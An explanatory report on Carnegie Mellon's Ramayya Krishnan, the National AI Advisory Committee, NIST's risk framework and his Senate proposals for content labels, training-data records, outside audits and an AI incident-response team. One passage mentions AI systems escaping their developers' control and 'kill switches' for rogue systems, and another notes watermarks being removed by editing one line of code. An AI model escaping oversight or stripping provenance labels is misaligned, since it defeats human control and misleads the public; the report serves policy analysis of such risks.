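# Ramayya Krishnan on trustworthy AI and US AI policy

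## Krishnan's career and his advice to the federal government

Ramayya Krishnan is a scholar of management science and information systems at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. In 2022 he joined the committee that advises the US president on artificial intelligence (AI), while running both CMU's college of information systems and public policy and a research centre on technology and society. In all of these posts he has focused on trustworthy AI, meaning AI that people have good reason to trust because it is reliable, safe, secure, fair and open to inspection. He wants developers to disclose more about their models, outside auditors to check them, and a standing body to deal with AI failures.

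### From operations research to AI policy

Krishnan trained as an engineer at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. NITRD's *Ramayya Krishnan*, a profile from the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists a first degree in mechanical engineering, a master's in industrial engineering and operations research, and a doctorate in management science and information systems. Operations research uses mathematical models to choose between courses of action, such as how to route trucks or schedule staff. He joined the Carnegie Mellon University faculty in 1988 and became interim dean of its Heinz College in 2008 and dean in 2009. Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics, succeeded him on 1 July 2025, according to the university's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*.

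His research concerns how consumers and social groups behave when digital systems record what they do, and the technical, business and policy problems that follow. That work put him close to AI policy well before chatbots made it a public subject, because predictive models are built from the records such systems collect. In 2019 he was president of INFORMS, the main professional society for operations research. He also advised governments on using data to make policy, and advised the president of the Asian Development Bank. He seems to have come to AI policy more through this advisory work than through computer science.

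The other base for that work was the Block Center for Technology and Society. Keith Block, a CMU alumnus and technology executive, and his wife Suzanne Kelley paid for its founding in 2019, and Krishnan was its first faculty director. Its stated purpose is to make emerging technologies work for everyone. In practice, it has commissioned research that officials can use and brought researchers and officials together. It houses CMU's Responsible AI Initiative and has a long-running interest in how technology changes jobs. Krishnan stepped down as director in July 2025, and Martin became interim director. CMU announced at the time that Krishnan would keep working on many of the centre's projects and on AIMSEC, a CMU centre for AI measurement that works with a federal standards agency.

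### NIST and its risk framework

That agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. NIST develops ways to measure things and publishes technical standards and guidance that others may adopt. It does not license products or punish companies, so its influence on AI depends on others choosing to use its work, or being told to by a president, Congress or a purchasing department.

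NIST's main contribution so far is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which it published in January 2023, as Congress had directed. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a company that wants software to screen job applicants would decide who in the company is responsible for the software's faults (govern) and work out what the software is for and which applicants it could harm (map). It would then measure the risk, for instance by comparing how often the software wrongly rejects qualified people from different groups, and manage it by acting on the results, which may mean dropping the product.

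The same document defines trustworthy AI, and federal advisers have mostly used its definition since. NIST considers a system trustworthy if it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. NIST wrote the framework to suit every country, industry and use, so it has no pass mark, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. To make it more concrete, NIST and outside groups can write "profiles", which are versions of the framework for one setting such as hiring or housing. Much of Krishnan's later work concerns the framework's "measure" function, which calls for testing but often cannot specify how to do it.

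### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence authorisation law. The committee advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office, a small White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. The Commerce Secretary picks the members and NIST provides the staff. The committee can make recommendations on a long list of subjects set out in the statute, including US competitiveness, the workforce, legal rights, international cooperation and the state of the science, but it cannot make rules or compel an agency to respond.

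In April 2022, the Commerce Secretary appointed Krishnan and 26 others, from 487 nominees, to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Dean Appointed to National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* gives the terms as three years and notes that the Secretary may reappoint members for a second consecutive term. Members receive no pay. The appointees included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, academics, a trade unionist and heads of non-profit groups.

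Two NAIAC rules help distinguish Krishnan's own views from the committee's. Members who mention NAIAC while speaking personally must add that the views are their own. The committee's reports express a consensus, and its *Year 1 Report* (2023) carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the complete opinion of any one member. Krishnan sat on two of the five working groups that drafted that report, one on research and development and one on international cooperation, each with about ten members. According to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), by April 2024 he co-chaired a group called AI Futures with Haniyeh Mahmoudian of the software company DataRobot. That group had taken on AI for science, AI hardware, and how to measure AI's effect on society and the economy. These roles suggest some of his interests but do not show that he wrote any particular passage in the reports.

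### What the committee proposed in 2023

The first-year report, from May 2023, contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes. Ten of the actions fall under the first theme, leadership in trustworthy AI, and most of those concern the government's own operations. NAIAC asked the White House to fill vacant posts, including director of the National AI Initiative Office, which had been vacant since August 2022. It also asked for a Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government, senior AI officials in every agency, and more money for NIST's AI programme, which it called underfunded. It proposed an executive order requiring at least three agencies to try the AI RMF and report on the results within a year. For private companies, it suggested gentler measures, such as training, purchasing policy and conditions on federal grants.

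The committee had evidence for starting there. Presidential orders had already told agencies to publish AI plans and inventories, but many had not complied. Of 40 cabinet-level and independent regulatory agencies, 36 had published no plan for regulating AI. Of 23 large agencies known to be using AI in 2020, 13 had published no inventory of their uses. Stanford researchers, including NAIAC member Daniel Ho, had compiled these figures. Since many agencies had not followed direct instructions from the president, more principles were unlikely to have much effect without officials whose job was to apply them.

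In the research chapter, which was closest to one of Krishnan's two groups, NAIAC called for research on how AI systems work among the people and institutions that use them, an "observatory" to measure AI progress worldwide, and a National AI Research Resource to give universities and small firms the computing power and data they cannot afford. Its workforce proposals included better federal labour statistics, a degree-granting academy for digital civil servants, and easier immigration for technical experts. NAIAC also wanted other countries to adopt the AI RMF and allied governments to set up a joint research institute.

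Four members, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, wrote a joint statement for the report's section of individual perspectives. Haven's research institute, Data & Society, also published it separately as *Member Perspective*. They welcomed many of the recommendations as answers to immediate needs but objected that the committee had no settled set of values behind them. They had argued for basing its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles from October 2022, and they called the report's citation of it insufficient. They wanted civil and human rights to come before corporate concerns. They also wanted a federal privacy law, audits in the public interest with redress for people harmed, and new protections for workers whom algorithms hire, monitor and fire.

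The disagreement has practical consequences. Under a risk framework, an organisation weighs harms against benefits and may decide that a certain rate of wrongful rejections is tolerable. Someone who starts from rights will reply that a wrongly rejected applicant is owed an explanation and a remedy regardless of that balance. Krishnan did not sign the statement and contributed no perspective of his own. The dissenters got some of what they asked for in October 2023, when the full committee recommended that agencies apply the AI RMF in a way that respects rights and define what algorithmic discrimination means within their own fields.

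### Existential risk

The same month, NAIAC took a position on existential risk, the possibility that AI could lead to human extinction or something comparably final. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), which is two sentences long, says that arguments about existential risk should not distract from the harms AI already causes or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society". It does not estimate how likely the danger is or argue that it is small. The statement sets priorities but is rather thin, since it leaves open how much attention existential risk should get once present harms have received theirs.

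NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (October 2023) reports on an August 2023 hearing with testimony from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi. Its findings include catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, election interference and systems that act in ways their developers do not understand. It adds that experts disagree about whether superhuman AI is feasible, and that many of these risks are extreme versions of familiar ones, such as misuse and unintended side effects. If so, the dispute over whether to prioritize present harms or catastrophic risks is partly resolved, because work on misuse or unreliable models addresses both. The argument is weaker for a system that escapes its developers' control, which has no close present-day equivalent among the harms the committee lists. The experts suggested remedies including licensing for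 some systems and "kill switches" for rogue ones, which the committee reported but did not adopt.

NAIAC's AI Futures group ran the hearing. Krishnan was the group's co-chair by the following April, though the findings name no members. In its *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), the Center for AI Policy reminded the committee that its legal remit expressly includes progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks. NAIAC's third safety paper that month, *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), proposed a federal rapid response team for AI failures, which Krishnan has also argued for under his own name.

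### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, the broadest federal action on AI up to that point. It required developers of AI that could threaten national security to run safety tests and share the results with the government, and it directed the Commerce Department to work on standards for labelling AI-made content. It also directed NIST to write guidelines for evaluating AI and for red teaming, which is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave, and to provide environments for such tests.

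Within the week, Krishnan told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) that the order was a "comprehensive" first step and that its commitments on safety, security and reliability were "the strongest I have seen globally". He wanted agencies to follow it with rules and Congress to pass legislation on the same themes, for both economic and national security. He thought lawmakers needed a strong base of technical talent to understand the tools they meant to regulate. He said developers could immediately publish guides to how they had trained their models, similar to food nutrition labels, as he had urged in Senate testimony that September. He also saw a "public policy race" between governments alongside the technological one, and thought it no coincidence that Biden had signed the order just before an international AI summit in Britain.

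The Block Center helped carry out the order by working through AI one use at a time. That summer it had met with officials and companies about issues the order later addressed, and by November it was helping industries write guidelines for particular applications. Steve Wray, its executive director, explained that AI in hiring is a different application from AI in health care or in a self-driving car. A report on using AI in various sectors was weeks away, and Wray said its main finding would be that no firm decisions had been made, because people were still working out the risks. Krishnan also distinguished between uses, saying that some regulators would ban facial recognition in crowds and autonomous weapons outright, while self-driving cars might be acceptable within limits.

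NAIAC was even more supportive. Its *In Support of the Executive Order* (2023) "strongly supports" the order and expresses particular pleasure that it includes the committee's own recommendations. In *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), Senator Maria Cantwell also described the order as building on the committee's work. NAIAC's second-year report lists its proposals alongside the order's provisions. The table below does the same for six of them and adds a judgment on how well each pair matches.

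| NAIAC's proposal, May 2023 | What the order did | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A senior AI official in every agency | Each agency must name a Chief AI Officer | Close |
| At least three agencies try out the AI RMF | Several departments, including Homeland Security and Commerce, are to adopt it | Goes beyond the proposal |
| A National AI Research Resource | A pilot of the same resource | Close |
| An Emerging Technology Council, perhaps under the vice president | A White House AI Council | Partial: AI only |
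| Lower immigration barriers for technical talent | Homeland Security reviews existing routes for AI experts | Partial |
| A degree-granting academy for digital civil servants | Officials identify priorities for AI hiring and speed it up | Loose |

The order overlaps with NAIAC's recommendations, especially in how the government organises itself, but the evidence that NAIAC caused the overlap is weaker. The order ties the research pilot to a separate task force that had already designed the resource, and NAIAC had drawn on earlier reports when it proposed a coordinating council. NAIAC probably increased support for ideas already in circulation.

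### After the revocation

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) closed its tracker of the order's implementation. Requirements that depended on the order alone, including the one that developers share safety tests, lost force that day. The legislation that Krishnan had called for in 2023, on grounds of economic and national security, would have been harder to undo because a president needs Congress to repeal a statute. The revocation did not affect the legal basis of NAIAC or the AI RMF, which both came from the 2020 Act. CMU's measurement centre with NIST was still running that summer.

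Both of Krishnan's institutions wrote advice for the new administration. The Block Center for Technology and Society sent incoming policymakers a memo with recommendations in six areas, presenting responsible innovation as a way for the United States to lead. NAIAC prepared a report, which survives in a copy marked as a draft, on ten subjects ranging from work and schooling to health, science and law enforcement. NAIAC suggested a "GI Bill" for AI skills (named after the law that paid for veterans' education), a national campaign to teach people the basics of AI, and a federal process for testing AI models before agencies use them. It also asked for more money for NIST and the AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Biden administration had set up inside NIST.

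Much of this repeats earlier advice, but the draft's first priority is American competitiveness and innovation, whereas the first theme in 2023 was trustworthy AI. The committee supported its points by citing Trump's first-term orders, including their language on civil liberties and public trust. It also credited him with signing the 2020 Act in December 2019, which cannot be right. The committee evidently wanted to show that safety testing and standards had been Republican policy too, a fair argument given his orders.

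NAIAC has shown little public activity since then. NIST's *NAIAC*, an archive list of the committee's publications as of 21 January 2025, has nothing later than October 2024 and omits the draft. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page last updated on 22 July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings. The committee still exists in law, and NIST still accepts nominations. NIST says that members may have to advise on Trump's AI Action Plan, but it gives out their names only on request. Krishnan's three-year term would have ended around April 2025, although the Post-Gazette had described the members as serving through that year. NIST's page does not show whether the Commerce Secretary reappointed him.

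## Mandatory labels, training data records and outside audits

Krishnan presented his main proposals for regulating AI to a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection on 12 September 2023. He was one of four witnesses, and he said he was speaking for himself and not for NAIAC. In his written testimony, Krishnan (2023) asked Congress to make federal agencies use the AI RMF, to make developers label AI-generated content and document their training data, and to require outside testing of AI systems that affect important decisions. He also proposed a standing body to respond to AI failures. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the printed record of the hearing, also includes the witnesses' later written answers and statements from three think tanks that opposed much of what he proposed.

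Krishnan objected to how much the leading AI companies kept secret. Developers of closed models did not disclose what data they had used or how they had carried out "alignment", the training meant to keep a model from giving harmful responses. He argued that this secrecy threatened people's privacy and security, allowed companies to use copyrighted work without paying for it, and exposed people to biased or unreliable systems. He also argued that people and businesses would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it, and that US companies would find it easier to compete as other countries set their own standards.

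### What Congress would require

The least controversial proposal was to require all federal agencies to use the AI RMF whenever they design, develop, buy, use or manage AI, which goes well beyond the trials that NAIAC had proposed that May. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas had already written an amendment with the same aim, and Victoria Espinel, a fellow NAIAC member who testified for the business software industry, supported government use of the framework. The framework has no pass mark, so a mandate would require agencies to follow a process without settling how safe the result must be. To address this, Krishnan proposed using the framework's profiles, which he said could set acceptable levels of risk for particular uses.

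Krishnan wanted a rule requiring developers to label the output of every model that produces content, whether or not its code is open. The label would include a watermark (a signal that lets software recognise the output as AI-made) and provenance data (a record of how the content was made and altered). Developers would also have to supply a tool that detects the label. He worried about faked audio and video of artists and politicians, and about students handing in AI-written work. He added that developers need labels too, because they train models on material from the internet, where a growing share of AI-made material can affect how well the models perform.

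Krishnan proposed standard documentation for training data, covering where the data came from, whether it was public or private, and what rights the developer had to use it. Developers would also have to show how they had checked the data for bias. They would respect websites' instructions not to copy their pages, and let owners withdraw data they had already collected. Krishnan compared the documentation to a nutrition label, which lists a product's contents in a standard form, and to audited accounts, because he wanted an independent party to be able to verify it. Independent checks make the proposal much stronger, because without them readers of the label would have to trust the developer's own account.

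The last requirement was a model validation report for AI in high-stakes uses such as health care, recruiting and criminal justice. NIST would write standards for each field that define what a system is for and how to measure its reliability. An auditor would test the system against those standards before anyone used it. Krishnan likened this to an "underwriters lab", after the American company that tests electrical products for safety. The comparison is useful but imperfect because, unlike a toaster, an AI system may change every week after it passes its test as the developer updates it, and may perform differently for each customer. Krishnan allowed for this by asking for continuous monitoring, with the amount depending on the risk.

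Krishnan referred senators several times to a Block Center memo on accountable AI that he wrote with colleagues. The memo uses the definition of AI in NIST's draft framework, which covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions with some autonomy. Under that definition, software that only ranks job applicants counts as AI, just as a chatbot does. Krishnan and his colleagues also thought that high-stakes uses would probably need new ways to hold both individuals and companies accountable.

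### An illustration: a hiring tool

Krishnan describes AI products as a pipeline that runs from training data to a model to an application. Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs and drafts emails to them. The company trains it on ten years of hospital hiring records and on text from the web. It sells the tool to a private hospital chain and to a hospital run by a federal agency.

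| Stage | What Krishnan's rules would require | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company records the sources of the hiring records and web text, its rights to them and its tests for bias | An outside auditor |
| Model | The company labels the emails that the tool drafts and provides a way to detect the label | Anyone who has the detection tool |
| Application | The company or hospital obtains a validation report on how well the tool ranks nurses | An outside auditor, using NIST's standards |
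| Federal use | The agency applies the AI RMF when it buys and runs the tool | The agency itself |

Suppose also that the hospitals' managers used to reject nurses who had taken time off to raise children. The bias analysis might reveal that few such nurses appear among the successful applicants in the records. The validation report would show whether the tool ranks them below equally qualified nurses.

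A real case that Espinel described shows why the data record is not enough. Hospitals used an algorithm to identify patients who needed urgent care, and its designers had used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Testing the algorithm on real patients exposed the problem, but an accurate list of data sources might not have, because the fault lay in what the algorithm predicted.

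The example also shows two gaps in the proposals. First, Krishnan did not specify whether the software company or the hospital would commission and pay for the validation report. Espinel argued that the law should give developers and users separate duties, since the developer knows the training data and the user knows how the tool affects people. Second, a mandate for all content would have required developers to watermark the emails, which they could not yet do reliably. Krishnan acknowledged that watermarking AI-written text "remains a challenge".

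### Removable labels and false alarms

Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, broadly supported labels but gave the most detailed criticism of them. In the Senate Commerce Committee record, he explains that people use "watermark" for several techniques. A visible notice on an image is easy to understand, but anyone can crop it out. An invisible signal in the pixels is harder to remove, though small companies and open-source developers may lack the skill to build a good one. A third technique is metadata with a cryptographic signature, which records each step in making a file and reveals most attempts to tamper with it. The industry coalition C2PA publishes a standard for this metadata, which WITNESS helped draft.

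Someone who wants to deceive people can use a model that adds no label. Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired the hearing, mentioned a case in which changing one line of open-source code removed image watermarks. A labelling law might therefore label only honest users' work. Krishnan accepted that watermarking would have to stay ahead of attempts to defeat it. In his written answers, he said labels should come with an enforceable code of conduct for AI-made media. The code would have a lead enforcement agency with enough money and legal power, such as the Federal Election Commission for political content or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for scams. This improves on the original proposal because it also covers people who misuse AI, including those who remove the label. He did not say what the code would prohibit.

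He also softened somewhat on whether labels should be compulsory. He called for a mandate in his testimony, and at the hearing he said yes when Senator Ben Ray Luján asked whether Congress should require labels. In writing, he still called a requirement an important step, but he conceded that some open-source models would never comply and wrote that voluntary adoption by all the major developers would be "a major step forward". He probably saw voluntary adoption as second best but easier to achieve. A rule for the largest developers would cover most of what people see, but extending it to every open-source model would be very hard to enforce because anyone can copy and change the code.

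Gregory was also concerned about privacy. He wanted labels to record how someone had used AI without identifying the person, since survivors of domestic violence may need anonymity and authoritarian governments could use the records to track critics. He would have allowed mandatory labels for some AI-made content but kept provenance records optional for everything else. He also warned against treating a label as proof of truth, because a state television channel can attach flawless records to propaganda and a citizen journalist may have good reasons to attach none. Krishnan also wrote that labels show where content came from and are not a judgment on what it says. In his testimony, he did not say whether a label could identify the user, a question Congress would have to settle before passing a mandate.

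Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, asked how often the best existing tools mistake authentic images for AI-made ones. Krishnan gave no error rate. He replied that he had proposed tools that read labels, and he cited four papers on identifying unlabelled deepfakes. The distinction is fair, because looking for a known signal is easier than judging an image by its appearance, but he should still have given a number. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of authentic photographs, for example, a news agency that checked 10,000 of them would get about 100 false alarms. Gregory's group had already seen members of the public use detection tools in ways that increased doubt about real footage. In another answer, Krishnan told Senator Brian Schatz that without a labelling standard, platforms would make errors in both directions and would need user complaints and oversight boards as well as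 software.

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought that a broad duty to disclose AI would be useless, because search engines, spellcheckers and voice assistants all use AI and people stop reading a notice they see everywhere. Her objection applies only partly to Krishnan's plan, which covers content that a model produces and leaves out most uses behind the scenes. But he did not exempt trivial content, and under his wording an email that AI had tidied up might need the same label as a faked speech. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which promotes innovation, opposed a simple disclosure rule, arguing that people often use AI precisely to write emails that sound human. She preferred that NIST support provenance standards such as C2PA's, which was part of what Krishnan wanted, but without the legal duty he proposed.

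### Trade secrets and consent

Rob Strayer, who spoke for large technology companies, told the subcommittee that developers already publish "model cards", short documents that describe a model's data, intended uses and limitations. He wanted any disclosure rule to vary with the risk and the audience, and to protect source code and other trade secrets. Krishnan replied in writing that the cards described training data only in general terms and followed no standard template. He said one way to monitor progress was a new index that scored developers on their openness. He did not ask for source code, and an auditor could in principle inspect sensitive data without publishing it. But he did not specify which details would be public and which only the auditor would see, and the companies' objection depends largely on that.

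Documentation would also help artists and publishers, who cannot ask for payment if they do not know a developer has used their work. Krishnan saw licensing as the eventual solution and disclosure as the first step. He described work at the University of Chicago that makes invisible changes to an image to prevent a model from learning the artist's style. A developer who wanted the original would then have to buy a licence. When Senator Maria Cantwell raised the difficulties of local newspapers, he said that developers should declare and pay for the articles they use, but that researchers should also measure how many readers AI services send to the newspapers' sites.

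In his testimony, Krishnan proposed letting developers train on web data unless its owners opted out, but at the hearing he said that a chatbot's users should have to opt in before the company could train on their conversations. Gregory preferred opting in for both, citing research on how defaults influence people's choices. Most people never change a default, so an opt-out rule for web data would leave developers with nearly all of it.

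### Who should do the checking

Like Krishnan, Espinel wanted a law, and she told Congress not to wait. Her organisation, BSA, whose members include Microsoft, IBM and the personnel software company Workday, wanted companies with high-risk systems to assess the likely harms every year and certify publicly that they had done so. But the companies' own staff would carry out the assessments. She argued that insiders can consider information that is hard to share with outsiders without exposing trade secrets or private data, and that they can fix the problems they find.

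Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses Krishnan's reason for wanting an auditor. In the illustration, the company selling the hiring tool would lose money if its assessment found bias, and the rejected nurses would have to trust the company's account. Internal assessments would work well as a first step, because they give an outside auditor something to examine. Krishnan's auditors might also have a conflict of interest if the companies choose and pay them, as companies do with financial auditors, and his testimony includes no safeguard against this.

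Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected the comparison with accounting in his letter in the Senate Commerce Committee record. He wrote that "auditing algorithms is not like auditing an accounting ledger", where the figures either add up or do not, and argued that no measure can establish the correct amount of privacy or safety. He also expected many audits to be out of date before they were complete, and thought that opponents of AI would use them to delay new products. He wanted regulators to examine the performance of systems rather than their design.

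Krishnan's validation report covers performance, and NIST's standards would give auditors something definite to check, but someone must still choose the standard. An auditor could test whether the hiring tool invites equal shares of men and women to interview, or whether it rejects qualified men and women at equal rates, and a tool may pass one test and fail the other. Omaar similarly argued that two shopping systems can both work perfectly but differ in how they treat poorer customers. The choice between such tests is political, and under Krishnan's plan NIST would end up making it. Thierer's point about delay is strongest for products that change weekly. Krishnan's reliance on monitoring partly answers it, although he did not say how large a change would require a new audit.

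Cruz argued that the country should "pause before we regulate", since laws on civil rights and credit reporting already apply to AI. Strayer also wanted Congress to look for gaps in existing law before it passed anything new. The nurses in the illustration could sue under the Civil Rights Act if the tool discriminated against women, but they would first have to find out that it had. The records and reports that Krishnan proposed would supply that evidence. Espinel similarly said her impact assessments would help companies notice when a system might break an existing law.

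Cruz also worried about paperwork, pointing to federal environmental reviews, which average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years. He asked Espinel for concrete evidence of what impact assessments would cost businesses of different sizes. She answered that Congress could limit the assessments to a few core subjects, but gave no figures. Krishnan didn't estimate the cost of outside audits either, and his testimony includes no exemption for small developers. That is a serious omission, because a fixed audit fee would take a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Microsoft's.

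Omaar added that the law should hold AI to the same standard as human decisions, which are often opaque too. She argued that if a biased manager and a biased program do the same harm, the penalty should be the same. This seems right for penalties, but it is weaker as an argument against testing, because one program can repeat the same mistake at every hospital that buys it, and an auditor can run it on thousands of sample applications, which nobody could do with a manager.

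### Which agencies should regulate

Krishnan wanted existing agencies to govern particular uses of AI under the laws they already enforce. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination, would oversee AI in hiring, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would oversee it in lending. Both would need more money and technical staff. NIST would develop tests with the energy and defence departments, and the FTC could monitor competition in the AI market.

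When Senator Peter Welch asked whether such a fragmented approach was the best one, Krishnan recommended adding a new agency or commission to coordinate standards with other countries, act as their single point of contact and build expertise that the rest of the government could use. Welch and Senator Michael Bennet had proposed a commission to regulate digital platforms and AI. Krishnan's version had a narrower job and left existing agencies to enforce the laws they already enforced. Thierer and Cruz both opposed new AI bureaucracies, and Thierer wanted agencies to exhaust their current powers first. Krishnan's division of labour has a practical advantage, since an employment regulator already understands hiring and would need to learn only about the software. Its weakness is that a general-purpose model falls within every agency's field, and he did not say which agency would check its training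 data.

### What governments have done since

Federal advisers continued to discuss these ideas without adopting them in full. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, published *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) after a public consultation on audits, assessments and certifications. In May 2024 NAIAC, the committee on which Krishnan sat, published *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024). NAIAC (2025) lists this record of proceedings among its "non-decisional" documents, so it does not commit the committee to a rule. The papers for that month's meeting (NAIAC, 2024) include a separate recommendation on minimum data transparency when the government buys AI.

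A speaker from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, argued for a modest version of Krishnan's nutrition label on the committee's data panel. *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel* proposes that every developer disclose at least which sources went into which dataset. The speaker concedes this disclosure would not make developers fully accountable, but says other forms of regulation cannot work without it. That supports Krishnan's decision to ask for data records and validation reports together.

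The federal testing process that NAIAC proposed to the Trump administration resembles Krishnan's idea of independent testing. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the committee wanted to build on FedRAMP, which vets the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Such a process would not cover a private hospital's hiring tool. *AI Training Data*, Allmann's briefing for a Virginia legislative commission, lists open training data and clear opt-outs as possible policies. Auditors, among others, might inspect the data.

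The European Union and California have gone further. The EU's AI Act, still in draft when the witnesses discussed it in 2023, became law in 2024. It requires developers to mark AI-made content in a form that software can detect, and to publish a summary of what they used to train general-purpose models. California passed two laws that year that resemble Krishnan's proposals even more closely. The AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires large providers to embed hidden labels in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, and AB 2013 requires developers to post a description of their training data. Neither law requires an outside auditor to confirm that description. The EU's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to hiring tools, and when they do, developers will generally be able to assess their own compliance, much as Espinel recommended.

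## Testing AI systems and responding to their failures

An audit describes an AI system only as it was when tested. In his 2023 testimony, Krishnan told senators that people would keep discovering new vulnerabilities, exploits and failures even with all his transparency measures in force, and that someone would have to respond quickly. He asked Congress for a standing body to do this, which he called a trust infrastructure, an AI CERT (after the computer emergency response teams that handle security flaws) or an ALRT (AI lead response team).

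Krishnan wanted one team to handle both security and safety problems. Computer security usually deals with vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses, and exploits, which are deliberate uses of those weaknesses. Safety includes failures that can happen without an attacker, such as a tool misreading a patient's notes.

### Failures that many systems share

In his testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee record, Krishnan also wanted the ALRT to limit "systemic risks", but he did not explain how they arise. The most likely source is shared models, because many AI products are software built on a model from one of a few large developers. One fault in such a model can affect hundreds of products.

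Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI tool that fails on 1% of days. On average, one tool fails each day, whether the tools run on 100 different models or the same one. But tools that share a model are much more likely to fail on the same day.

| On a given day | 100 separate models | Half of each tool's failures come from a shared model | All failures come from a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
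| Chance that no tool fails | 37% | 60% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 0.5% | 1% |

With separate models, the chance that all 100 fail together is 0.01 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is effectively zero. With a fully shared model, it is 1%, or three to four days a year. Real products probably fall between these two cases because each supplier adds its own instructions and checks, but the middle column shows that even partial sharing makes a joint failure a realistic possibility.

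An auditor who tests the tools one at a time would measure the same 1% in every column. Krishnan's validation reports would therefore not show the problem, and only a body that receives reports from many users could detect it. This is a stronger argument for the ALRT than the one he gave the Senate. Sharing a model also means that one repair to it can fix every product built on it.

### How the trust infrastructure would work

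Krishnan wanted the ALRT to connect developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and users. It would catalogue incidents, test models, recommend solutions and share good practice. An incident might begin when a nurse notices that a tool for summarising patients' notes lists a blood thinner as a current prescription, although a doctor stopped it a week earlier.

1. The hospital reports the error. The ALRT adds it to its catalogue and finds similar reports from an insurer and a pharmacy chain, which use different products.
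2. Analysts run the same notes through all three products and through the underlying model alone. The model makes the error in 6 of 100 long notes, so the fault lies there and not in the hospital's software.
3. The ALRT privately tells the developer, which retrains the model. Analysts then repeat the test and check that the new version has not started making other mistakes.
4. The ALRT advises everyone who uses the model to install the new version and, until then, to have a pharmacist check each list of drugs.

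Without such a body, the hospital would complain to its supplier. The supplier might fix its product by rewording an instruction to the model, but the insurer and the pharmacy would still have the fault.

In November 1988, a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The Pentagon's research agency responded by funding a computer emergency response team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). The team takes reports of security flaws, privately warns the makers of the software, and publishes the details once they have had time to prepare a fix. Krishnan thought AI needed an equivalent institution. He called the existing public databases of AI incidents and attacks, and a mass red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference that summer, important but not sufficient.

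He urged Congress to build the ALRT quickly within existing federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which outside organisations run for the government under long-term contracts. His requirements for the team included protecting commercial, government and military networks, and combining open work with classified work on threats such as AI-assisted biological weapons. An FFRDC fits these requirements because it can employ people with security clearances and has no AI product to sell. The SEI is an FFRDC, so Krishnan's university stood to benefit, although he did not name a particular centre.

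NAIAC recommended a federal rapid response team the following month. In late 2023 the SEI also set up an AI Security Incident Response Team, which handles attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. The SEI's team addresses the security part of Krishnan's idea much better than it addresses the nurse's problem.

### AIMSEC and its four phases

Krishnan has since worked mainly on testing. In 2023 CMU and NIST held a workshop where academics and people from banking, health care and consulting discussed what was stopping companies from applying the AI RMF. CMU joined the consortium of NIST's AI Safety Institute in February 2024, and AIMSEC records that its faculty contributed to NIST's guidelines on red teaming that April. In September 2024 NIST awarded the university $6 million to establish AIMSEC.

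In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name and putting more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. AIMSEC has always described its work as measurement, which may have made it easier to keep. AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk* lists three goals: to develop better methods for evaluating risk, to test those methods with companies and public bodies, and to produce software and training that others can use.

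AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides evaluation into four phases. In scoping, the team defines what the system is for and what data and analysis the job requires. In model testing, it uses existing records to decide whether the system is worth testing further. In red teaming, technical and domain experts look for weaknesses and challenge the model's assumptions. Field testing uses pilots to measure the effect on real users. For the note-summarising tool, scoping might establish that a wrong drug is far worse than a clumsy sentence, and model testing would then count the wrong drugs in its summaries of old notes. A field test would show whether busy nurses catch the remaining mistakes.

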